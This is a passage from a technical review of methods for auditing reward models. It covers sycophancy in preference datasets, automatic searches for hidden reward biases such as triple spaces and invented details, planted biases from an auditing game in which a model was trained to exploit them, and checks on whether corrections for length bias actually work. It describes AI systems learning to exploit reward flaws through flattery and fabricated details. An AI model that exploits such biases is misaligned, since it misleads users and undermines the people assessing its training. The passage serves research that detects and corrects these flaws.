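If human comparisons are the source of sycophancy, the preferred responses in preference datasets should be more agreeable than the rejected ones. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices with the others held equal. Raters favoured truthfulness, but matching the user's beliefs was also one of the strongest predictors of their choices. No single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

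*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition of sycophancy, counting agreement only when the response should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. A language model first judged how well the evidence supported each of the user's claims, then rated each response from strong disagreement to explicit validation.

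Their table of preferences covers three datasets. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a website who vote on anonymous responses, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The margin is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
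|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them, because the preference for agreement is small and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the margin for invalid moral claims is the largest in the table.

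A small preference in the data can also become a large one in a reward model. Singhal and colleagues found a strong correlation between length and reward in a dataset where the longer response had won only 55.7% of the time. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 59% of the pairs that differed in agreeableness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on the datasets, so we don't know whether a reward model would weaken or amplify this preference. A reward model might also learn from many valid claims that agreement is good, and then reward agreement with invalid ones.

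Two datasets weakly support the conjecture about people who rate responses to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters rate responses to prompts they wrote, and HH-RLHF's workers were asked to judge as if they had written the requests. Both datasets have larger margins than Community Alignment, but the three also differ in their prompts, response formats and instructions, any of which could explain the difference.

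### Written rubrics and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied language-model judges that score responses according to a written rubric, which can replace a trained reward model. They searched for 20 values that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy and had a language model write rubrics for them. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", although the request had not mentioned sycophancy.

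Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was trained with GRPO against two rubrics for each value, one emphasising the value and one emphasising its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics emphasising the values, 36.9% with those emphasising their opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The rubric emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite for all 20 values. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions, so prosocial rubrics don't generally cause sycophancy.

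The difference grew steadily during training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. An auditor could look for such a bias in advance by running best-of-n with the rubric's scores, but would need many prompts. With one response per prompt and 300 separate prompts for each rubric, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, which is larger than the effect.

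The study's largest effect came from user profiles, which many chatbots add to each conversation, and did not involve a reward. Placing a one-paragraph profile directly before a message written for that person increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 points, with an average of 7.0. A profile of someone else made little difference, and 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The profiles were synthetic and clearer than real ones, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

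The profile is part of the prompt in tilted sampling. If a developer's chatbot will receive profiles, an auditor who leaves them out will start from the wrong base rate of agreement and may get different scores from the reward model. The auditor should use the same profile to draw and score the responses, then compare tilted and untilted samples. Otherwise, the auditor could attribute agreement to the reward model when the profile caused it.

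### Definitions

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Social Sycophancy* that most tests miss much of the problem because they need a stated belief that can be checked. A person who asks for advice about a "difficult" coworker hasn't stated one, but a response can still accept their one-sided account. The paper defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Its measures include emotional validation, approval of bad behaviour and acceptance of the user's framing.

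Cheng and colleagues report that language models gave emotional validation in 76% of responses to open-ended requests for personal advice, while people did so in 22%. They also report that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences between preferred and rejected responses as small.

How sycophancy is defined can reverse a ranking of models. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of the models they tested, whereas an earlier study of factual agreement had found it the most sycophantic. Two audits of a reward model could disagree in the same way. A reward model that raises both sympathy and factual accuracy would look worse on emotional validation and better on answer sycophancy.

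Broad definitions of sycophancy can count harmless responses as sycophantic. Comparing models with people helps to set a baseline, but a chatbot that is kinder than a stranger on the internet isn't necessarily too kind. Narrow definitions can also count harmless responses in borderline cases. One of Shapira and colleagues' prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and a response that agrees hardly misleads anyone.

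Even for factual questions, a reward model may give agreement a high score because it rewards deference to the user or because it has learned the fact incorrectly. An auditor can separate these causes by scoring plain statements of the right and wrong answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. If the wrong answer scores higher both times, the reward model has probably learned the fact incorrectly. If it scores higher only when the user suggests it, the reward model is rewarding deference.

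## Finding preferences nobody had listed

The audits so far began with a trait that someone already suspected, such as length or agreement. To look for others, an auditor can compare tilted and untilted responses to the same prompts and ask what differs:

1. For each prompt, draw a pool of responses from the base model and score them. Pick one response with probability proportional to exp(r/β) and another completely at random.
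2. Show the pair to people or to a language model, in random order and without revealing which response is tilted, and ask how the two differ. Count which differences keep turning up on the tilted side.
3. Turn each of these descriptions into a yes-or-no question about a single response, such as "Does it end with an offer of further help?"
4. Answer the question for responses to fresh prompts, and calculate how much the tilt changes the trait's frequency.
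5. Edit some responses to add or remove the trait, change as little else as possible, and score them again.

Step 4 measures preference under tilting, and step 5 measures pairwise preference. The two can disagree, because a trait may become more common under tilting only because it appears alongside something else that scores well. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), for example, four reward models scored versions of a response with the keyword "AI" lower on average than versions without it, but in best-of-n sampling they scored responses with the keyword higher on average.

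### Testing many descriptions

We call the person or language model in step 2 the describer. A describer can easily produce hundreds of candidate traits. If an auditor tests 320 traits unrelated to the reward, each at the usual 5% significance level, about 16 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction corrects for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of traits tested, so with 320 traits the uncorrected p-value must be below 0.00016. It is often better to choose, say, ten promising traits using one set of prompts and test them on a second set, which raises the threshold to 0.005.

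The second set has to be new. The describer noticed each trait because it stood out in the first set, so testing on the same responses would tend to confirm the trait and exaggerate its size.

A language model may also propose traits based on its training rather than on the reward scores. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested whether their method missed important biases by adding random noise and a bonus for openings such as "Sure" to a reward model's scores. The language model that proposed traits from these scores could still propose this one when the noise was much larger than the bonus, which suggests that it was not relying on the scores alone. An auditor can check for this by shuffling the scores and seeing whether the proposals change.

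Later tests can rule out wrong proposals, but they can't add traits that the describer never mentioned. Using several language models and some human readers makes such omissions less likely.

### An automatic search

Wang and colleagues built a search that proposes traits, tests them and refines the best ones. They define a bias as a trait that the reward model favours and a better judge does not. For a trait A, they make pairs of responses that differ in A and as little else as possible, and calculate two numbers:

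R(A) = average of [score of the version with A − score of the version without A]

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half

A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human raters.

Another definition in the paper, which requires no editing, is the average reward of natural responses with the trait minus the average reward of those without it. This is the mean gap that determines the effect of a weak tilt. Wang and colleagues did not use it because responses with a rare trait are hard to sample.

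The search ran separately on each of 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice or for a how-to guide. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, wrote responses to prompts on each topic. The researchers showed the describer several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and it proposed features more common among the ones the reward model favoured. They did not tell the describer that they were looking for reward-model biases, so that it would not simply repeat known ones. They also reversed the scores and asked for features of the responses now labelled "low-scoring", to steer it towards undesirable traits.

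High-scoring and low-scoring responses in such a mixed pool may come from different models. A proposed trait could therefore distinguish a large model from a small one without affecting the score. The editing test guards against this because both versions come from the same original response.

The search then ran for five rounds. It started with 64 traits, estimated R and J for each on a small batch of prompts, and kept the 16 with the best combinations of high R and low J. A language model wrote four variations of each of the 16, and the next round tested those variations on new prompts. In total, the search tested 320 traits and kept up to ten.

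The researchers tested these finalists on held-out prompts with a Bonferroni correction, using language models from three companies to make the edits. They then removed duplicates and any traits that people would not mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

In the final test, on prompts that the search had never used, a trait had to hold up with at least two of the three editing models. To test this, the researchers doubled the second-smallest of the three p-values and multiplied it by 17 to correct for the number of candidates. For example, p-values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.4 would give 2 · 0.0002 · 17 = 0.0068, which passes their threshold of 0.01 even though the effect was not significant with one editing model. Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

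### Triple spaces and invented details

The reward model in this study was Skywork-V2-8B, built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It led RewardBench 2 at the time and had the smallest gap between easy and hard pairs in the RM-Bench results above.

The oddest finding was that it often scores a response higher if there are three spaces between words instead of one. The search reached this trait in four steps, on prompts asking for the assistant's opinion of political events or politicians:

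| Step | Trait | Change in score, R | Judge's preference, J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of proposals started from a single response with a typing error. The first two traits lowered the score and were probably kept because the judge rated them so poorly. Each row uses a different small batch of prompts, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 may be noise. On other topics, the reward model favoured triple spaces more often than not when the prompt was conversational and included a request for plain text.

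The second case study used questions about plausible but made-up events. The search had found the trait of quoting a named official as evidence without giving a source. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote their own description asking for specific invented details that were "not overtly wrong". Adding such details raised the reward model's score by an average of 2.52 ± 0.51, but the judge preferred the version with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a gap of 2.52 means that 93% of raters would be predicted to choose the invented details.

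The edits are a weak point of this method. The researchers told the editing models to keep the length roughly the same, but many of the original responses were very short refusals. In one of the paper's examples, for a different trait, the edit expands "I can't help with this" from 5 words to 29. The reward model might favour almost any extra content over a bare refusal. Adding an equally long but harmless sentence to the same refusals would show how much of the gain comes from the trait itself. (Triple spaces don't have this problem, because the words stay the same.)

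Using a single language model as the judge is another limitation. One of the 17 candidates is a suggestion that someone who believes a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing them distress, and not everyone would call that a fault.

Wang and colleagues also compared their search with a flat search over hypotheses, which proposes all 320 traits at the start, tests them once and keeps the best. They call this "best-of-N", though it selects among traits rather than responses. Their search found more and stronger biases with five rounds and four variations per trait than with three rounds and eight variations, and the flat search did worst. They ran each version only once and say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

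### Would a tilted sample have shown them?

Wang and colleagues measured how often each of the 17 candidate traits appeared in responses before editing. Five, including triple spaces and the closing phrase "Hope this helps!", appeared in 0.0% of responses, and three more appeared in 2% or less. A comparison of tilted and untilted responses would almost certainly have missed these eight.

A very rare trait, like "sonder" in the earlier example, can stay rare even under a strong tilt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, a model trained against the reward model might never learn some of the biases they describe. The other nine candidates had frequencies between 5.5% and 33.1%, which a tilt could noticeably change.

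Their describer had the same limitation. In tests with planted preferences, it was most likely to propose the right trait when a moderate share of the responses had it, though the exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten trials per condition. The later rounds partly make up for this limitation, because a variation of a proposed trait doesn't have to appear in any sampled response.

### RewardExplainer

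In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to name traits that might explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another. The language model is given the prompt, both responses, and which one scored higher. Two edits then test each trait. Adding the trait to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower that response's score.

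The describer was a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it to imitate example explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposed traits for 4,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used DPO to make it favour traits that had passed both edits over traits that had not. The table shows the share of traits that passed both edits on 300 new pairs, with three traits per pair.

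| Source of the proposed traits | FsfairX | Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Describer, imitation only | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| Describer, trained on edit results | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

Training on the edit results helped with all three reward models, but more than half of the proposed traits still failed at least one of the two edits. The test is also lenient, because it counts any change in the right direction, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the traits would pass both. An auditor should therefore treat the proposed traits as hypotheses and test each on many prompts.

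One of the paper's examples shows why editing both responses is better than editing only one. The prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed trait is answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. But that response had been muddled about whether cattle have wings, so the edit also made it more accurate. In the higher-scoring response, the edit to remove the trait moved the same statement from the beginning to the middle, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. The answer stayed correct, so this is better evidence that the reward model favours putting it first.

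To look for biases, He and colleagues kept only traits that passed both edits and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with a human preference. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, they identified six suspect traits, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's details. Two others, using more assertive wording and adding precise ranges of uncertainty, seem to conflict.

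Using human preferences avoids relying on a language model to decide what is undesirable. However, raters often disagree, so some of these disagreements with the reward model may come from careless or unusual ratings. Even where the human was right, something other than the trait may have misled the reward model on that pair.

### Planted biases

With a real reward model, nobody knows how many preferences a search has missed. One solution is to plant some and see how many the search recovers. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic invented 52 reward-model biases for an auditing exercise in 2025, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reprints the full list. The invented biases include preferences for recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with a decimal place ("August has 31.0 days") and German responses that ask the user for a tip.

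No reward model had these preferences, but Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models did, and then to exploit them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, needed a reward that matched the list, so they had a language model judge which of the biases each response could have followed and which it did follow. A response scored one point for each bias that met both conditions. If reward models supposedly penalised something, the response earned the point by leaving it out.

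This score can also be used to test tilted sampling. One auditor uses it to tilt a base model, and a second auditor, who sees only the responses and their scores, tries to work out the list of preferences. Any preference the second auditor reports that isn't on the list is either a mistake, a scoring error by the language model, or a side effect. For instance, writing "kilometre" instead of "km" makes a response slightly longer, so the tilt could increase length even though the score doesn't reward it. Planting the preferences in an actual reward model, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold type, would be more realistic, but that reward model would also have natural biases that nobody had listed.

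The next table estimates what the second auditor would see for four of the planted biases at β = 1, where one point of reward multiplies the odds of a trait by 2.72. The base rates and the shares of prompts are invented. The last two columns give the expected number of responses that show the trait, first without the tilt and then with it, for one response per prompt.

| Planted preference | Share of ordinary prompts where it applies | Base rate on those prompts | 500 ordinary prompts | 100 prompts on the topic |
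|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units written out in full | 20% | 50% | 50 → 73 | 50 → 73 |
| Health answers that don't suggest a doctor | 4% | 5% | 1 → 2.5 | 5 → 12.5 |
| Chocolate in recipes | 2% | 10% | 1 → 2.3 | 10 → 23 |
| German answers that ask for a tip | 1% | 0.01% | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Ordinary prompts would reveal only the preference for full units. Finding the preferences about doctors and chocolate would require prompts on those topics, preferably with a separate comparison for each, so that the describer does not have to notice a change in ten recipes among 500 responses. The preference for asking for a tip would not show up even with 100 German prompts, because the base model almost never asks for one. An auditor could confirm that preference by editing responses, but would have to think of it first.

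Many of the 52 biases depend on the kind of prompt. Fifteen each concern a single programming or markup language, such as Ruby or Perl, and nine concern responses in a language other than English. An audit that used only English prompts without code would miss all 24, however many samples it drew.

Kocher and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a different method. They compared the next-token predictions of a language model trained on the list with those of the original model, and found words related to about a third of the biases. The biases they found depended on the text they used. With Spanish and multilingual text, for example, they found colour words, which match a planted preference for naming colours in Spanish responses.

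The choice of prompts within a topic matters too. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 100 prompts for each bias they tested, and deliberately asked for things where following the bias would be absurd. For the bias towards adding chocolate to recipes, one such prompt asked for a hummus recipe. These prompts work well for detecting a model that already adds chocolate to everything. They would work poorly for tilted sampling, because an ordinary base model never puts chocolate in hummus, so there would be no responses with chocolate for the tilt to favour. Prompts for biscuit or cake recipes would work better, since only some of the base model's responses would contain chocolate.

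A preference can affect training even if an audit misses it for lack of suitable prompts. If 2% of 100,000 training prompts are about recipes, the language model will be trained on 2,000 recipe prompts, and the reward model could give higher scores to responses with chocolate on many of them.

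## Checking whether a bias has really been removed

When an audit finds an unwanted preference, the developer may try to correct the reward model. The usual check is to score a fixed set of responses, such as the pairs in RewardBench, before and after the correction. A corrected reward model can pass this check and still favour the same trait, or a new one, when the developer uses its scores to select responses. The fixed set contains responses collected earlier, often from other language models. A tilt puts extra weight on the highest-scoring responses of one base model, where the correlations between length, confidence and quality may differ from those in the fixed set.

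*Reward Bias Substitution* offers a theory of this gap and retests two published corrections under best-of-n.

### Subtracting the average score for each length

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct a reward model's scores without changing the model. They assume that each score is a true reward plus a bias that depends only on the response's length. To estimate the bias, they fit a smooth curve of score against length over many responses, then subtract the curve's height at each response's length from its score. LOWESS, the fitting method, fits a separate straight line around each length, giving more weight to responses of similar length, and then refits with less weight on outliers. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on a single CPU.

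On RewardBench, calibration raised the scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. The individual changes ranged from −1.02 to +9.22. A flat penalty per character raised scores by 2.18 points.

The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length. In the earlier example with 100-token and 300-token responses, the reward model whose scores did not depend on length itself gave long responses 1.2 points on average and short ones 0.4, because more of the long ones were good. Calibration would subtract those averages, penalizing long responses by 0.8 points relative to short ones. At β = 1, the share of good responses under the tilt would fall from 83% to 78%. Calibration would still appear to have worked, because the correlation between length and score would be exactly zero.

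Pooling prompts causes a second problem. Suppose a reward model is indifferent to length, but one prompt attracts short answers and low scores and another attracts long answers and high scores. For simplicity, the calibration here fits one straight line to all four responses:

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Simple question | 200 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
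| Complex question | 300 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Complex question | 400 | 3.0 | −0.2 |

The line rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. After calibration, the pooled correlation is zero, but for each prompt the shorter response now scores 0.8 points higher. At β = 1, the tilt would multiply the shorter response's odds by 2.2.

Something like this happened in the retest, which applied the calibration to five reward models, four of them among the best available. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the mean absolute correlation between length and reward, pooled over prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, all four leading reward models ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than the correlations before calibration. The error went the other way on GSM8K's mathematics problems, where all five reward models ended with positive correlations within prompts, and those of the four leading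 models were larger than before calibration.

Best-of-n results were also mixed. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

Huang and colleagues had earlier tested calibration in training and got better results. They generated five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, used the calibrated scores to label preference pairs, and trained language models on the pairs with DPO. The length-adjusted win rate rose in all four combinations of language model and reward model. This is good evidence that calibration can help, but a win rate doesn't show which other traits changed.

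To fix the pooling problem, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting. In the table, the fitted line would then be flat and the scores would keep their original differences. This does not fix the first problem, which arises within a single prompt.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations. The last layer turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers h, and the reward head, a small linear layer, turns h into a score. They average h over wordy correct solutions and over concise correct solutions to the same problems, take the difference between the averages, and scale it to length one. The result is a direction p that stands for wordiness. They then replace h with

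h − α · (p · h) · p

where p · h measures how far h points in the wordy direction. With α = 1, which they used for length, this component disappears entirely. If w is the reward head's list of weights, the edit lowers the score by (p · h) · (w · p), so it matters only as far as the head was using that direction.

They tested the edit under selection, with 64 candidates per prompt. On 512 AlpacaEval prompts that they had not used to find p, the mean absolute correlation between length and reward within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The edit did better than calibration on both AlpacaEval measures. (Fein and Lamparth led both this work and the retest of calibration, so an independent comparison would be welcome.)

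A direction p found on one kind of data does not transfer to every other kind. For AlpacaEval, the researchers had to find a new p from responses to similar prompts, because they did not want to rely on the one from mathematics. The method failed for sycophancy. They could not reduce the reward models' agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other drawback. The activations seem to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

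### Choosing the correction for each dataset

*BiasReducer* keeps the activations and edits the reward head. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. A small encoder network learns one internal measure for each attribute, partly from natural differences between responses and partly from rewrites that change the attribute on purpose. For each attribute, C is the list of covariances between that measure and the numbers in h. The edited weights are

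w′ = w − λ · [(w · C)/(C · C)] · C

At λ = 1, the edited score has zero covariance with the measured attribute on the training responses. The method picks the λ that changes scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by at most 2 percentage points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they vary with the scores and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits.

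Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs. It rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about chance level, on the human votes for shorter, plainer answers described earlier.

The researchers also tested best-of-n selection and GRPO training, using one of the reward models, RM-Mistral, and two base models. With n at 16, 64 and 256, the edited reward model chose less wordy responses of similar quality. The next table shows the GRPO results, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5. Quality runs from 1 to 10, and lower is better for verbosity and sycophancy.

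| Base model | Reward model | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is the most thorough of the three tests because it covers two base models and more than one trait. However, it leaves out confidence, even though there is a particular reason to watch it.

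### What a correction can do

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies a correction by comparing two tilted distributions with the same base model and the same β, one using the original reward model and one using the corrected version. The classification depends on whether true quality rose and whether the average of any unwanted trait other than the one targeted by the correction changed.

| | No other unwanted trait changes | Another unwanted trait changes |
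|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Quality stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on which fixed set the developer used to estimate the correction. For example, a correction fitted to human votes might remove the bias, while one fitted to a language model's judgements might overcorrect.

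The second column counts changes in either direction, so a length correction that also made responses less sycophantic would be labeled a contaminated success, even though the side effect is an improvement. An auditor should therefore report the direction of each change along with the label.

### Why a fixed set cannot tell these apart

By Theorem 3.9, no score computed on a fixed set can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds for accuracy, correlations and any combination of them, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response in the set. The proof changes only the base model and keeps the fixed set, the reward model, the correction and β the same.

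A small version with invented numbers shows how it works. Each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, measured in standard deviations from the base model's average. The reward is length + 0.5 · confidence + quality, only quality is truly valuable, and the correction removes the length term. If the traits are normally distributed, a tilt raises the average of each trait by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing the length term therefore lowers each average by that trait's covariance with length, divided by β. With β = 1, and confidence and quality unrelated, four base models give four outcomes:

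| Base model | Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by one standard deviation in every row. The fixed set doesn't involve the base model, so every score computed on it is the same for all four.

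In base model C, long responses tend to be less confident. Tilting with the original reward model left confidence unchanged, because favouring length lowered it by 0.5 and favouring confidence raised it by 0.5. The correction removed the effect of length, so the reward model's existing bias towards confidence became visible.

The theorem shows that such base models exist but doesn't show that they are common. There is some evidence that the problem matters in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest model after PPO training.

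Theorem 3.10, the positive half of the result, shows that one can always identify the outcome from the average quality and the average of every unwanted trait under both tilted distributions. This is nearly true by definition, since those averages define the outcomes, but the theorem is useful for specifying what to measure.

None of them requires training. An auditor can draw one pool of responses from the base model, score it with both versions of the reward model, and weight it by each set of scores. The pool is also a fixed set in a sense, but the first theorem does not apply to it because a different base model would have produced a different pool. The earlier warnings about effective sample size apply to both sets of weights.

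### Traits missing from the list

The positive result assumes that the list of unwanted traits is complete, which nobody can guarantee. Few auditors would have thought to list triple spaces, for example, yet these raised one reward model's scores. If the auditor in the example forgot to measure confidence, base model B would look like A, and C would look like D. As the paper acknowledges, its method can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel".

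One can reduce this risk by repeating the previous section's open-ended comparison, now comparing responses picked with the original reward model's weights to responses picked with the corrected weights.

Other assumptions are easier to live with but can still hide a failure:

- The theory divides traits into relevant and unwanted ones. Length is partly both, since a longer answer may be more complete. The definition puts such a trait on the relevant side, so a shift towards it doesn't count as substitution.
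- Only averages count. If a correction made half the responses overconfident and the other half too hesitant, average confidence might not move.
- Each trait must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. An answer can't contain more exclamation marks than it has characters, so traits that count items in the text only roughly satisfy this.
- Someone has to measure true quality. In practice this means a test with known answers or a judge, and a judge may share the reward model's bias.

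### A length penalty in training

To see substitution in an actual training run, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork V2 reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
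| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU and length would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the base model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

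The paper's explanation is that hedges add words, so a penalty on length discourages them. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

That explanation is plausible for the rise in confidence, but the rise was only 0.04, which is small compared with the 15-point loss in accuracy. The penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way, for instance by cutting out useful recall before the answer. It may also have pushed against a bias that the reward model didn't have, since Fein and colleagues list this model among those that already overcorrect for length. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that the usual checks miss, but it gives less evidence about a well-fitted correction of a real bias.

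Suppressing one bias could also push a model towards sycophancy. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer of every post to be at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the prompt. When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, the researchers found no reliable link with length.

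Favouring short responses could make base models like these side more often with users who are wrong. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment, though that experiment used a different measure. This possible link is a reason to measure sycophancy after a length correction, even though it may not rise.

### What to measure and report

Few developers of corrections have made these measurements. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published corrections and finds that none has enough evidence to show it succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting the retests. Another twelve reported higher quality after selection or training but did not track a stated list of other traits. The remaining thirteen did not measure quality after selection or training, and none of the 30 measured confidence at that stage.

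The paper recommends running best-of-n, or a short training run, with the corrected reward model and reporting how length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness change. The original reward model should be tested the same way, because the outcomes are differences between the two models' results.

It also recommends reporting the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because a correction usually changes the spread and therefore the strength of the tilt at a given β. If the three traits in the normal-distribution example are uncorrelated in the fixed set, removing the length term reduces the standard deviation of the scores in that set from 1.5 to 1.12. If a developer then rescaled the scores to their original spread, the average confidence under the tilt would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 standard deviations, and base model A's clean success would become a contaminated one. Some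 PPO implementations rescale rewards automatically during training, so this can happen unintentionally.

Finally, developers should repeat the test with at least two base models from different families. If the correction improves quality with one and lowers it with the other, they will know that its success depends on the base model, though two models can't cover every case the theorem allows.

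## Strong tilts, reward-model error and trained models

When a trait becomes common under a strong tilt, an auditor still has to find out whether the reward model has a stable preference for the trait or badly overrates a few rare texts that happen to contain it. The auditor also has to find out whether a language model trained against the reward model picks up the trait.

### Overestimated responses

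A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it, so picking the highest-scoring response favours both good responses and overestimated ones. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Khalaf and colleagues apply the term to best-of-n.

If the errors are ordinary noise, selection still improves quality. Gao and colleagues analyze the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point of score then comes with Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)] extra points of quality on average. If the error has half the variance of the quality, an average of two thirds of any gain in score is a gain in quality, no matter how strong the selection is.

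Rare, large errors have a different effect. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of responses exactly right, and their quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% are broken texts with a quality of −2, which the reward model scores as 4.

| n | Broken texts | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.10 | 1.21 |
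| 32 | 27% | 2.60 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 92% | 3.91 | −1.59 |

The score keeps rising as n increases, but quality peaks at about n = 13 and ends up far below the base model's. An auditor who tried only n = 256 would conclude that this reward model mainly favours broken text, although it judges 99% of responses perfectly. At n = 4, the same auditor would mostly see better answers.

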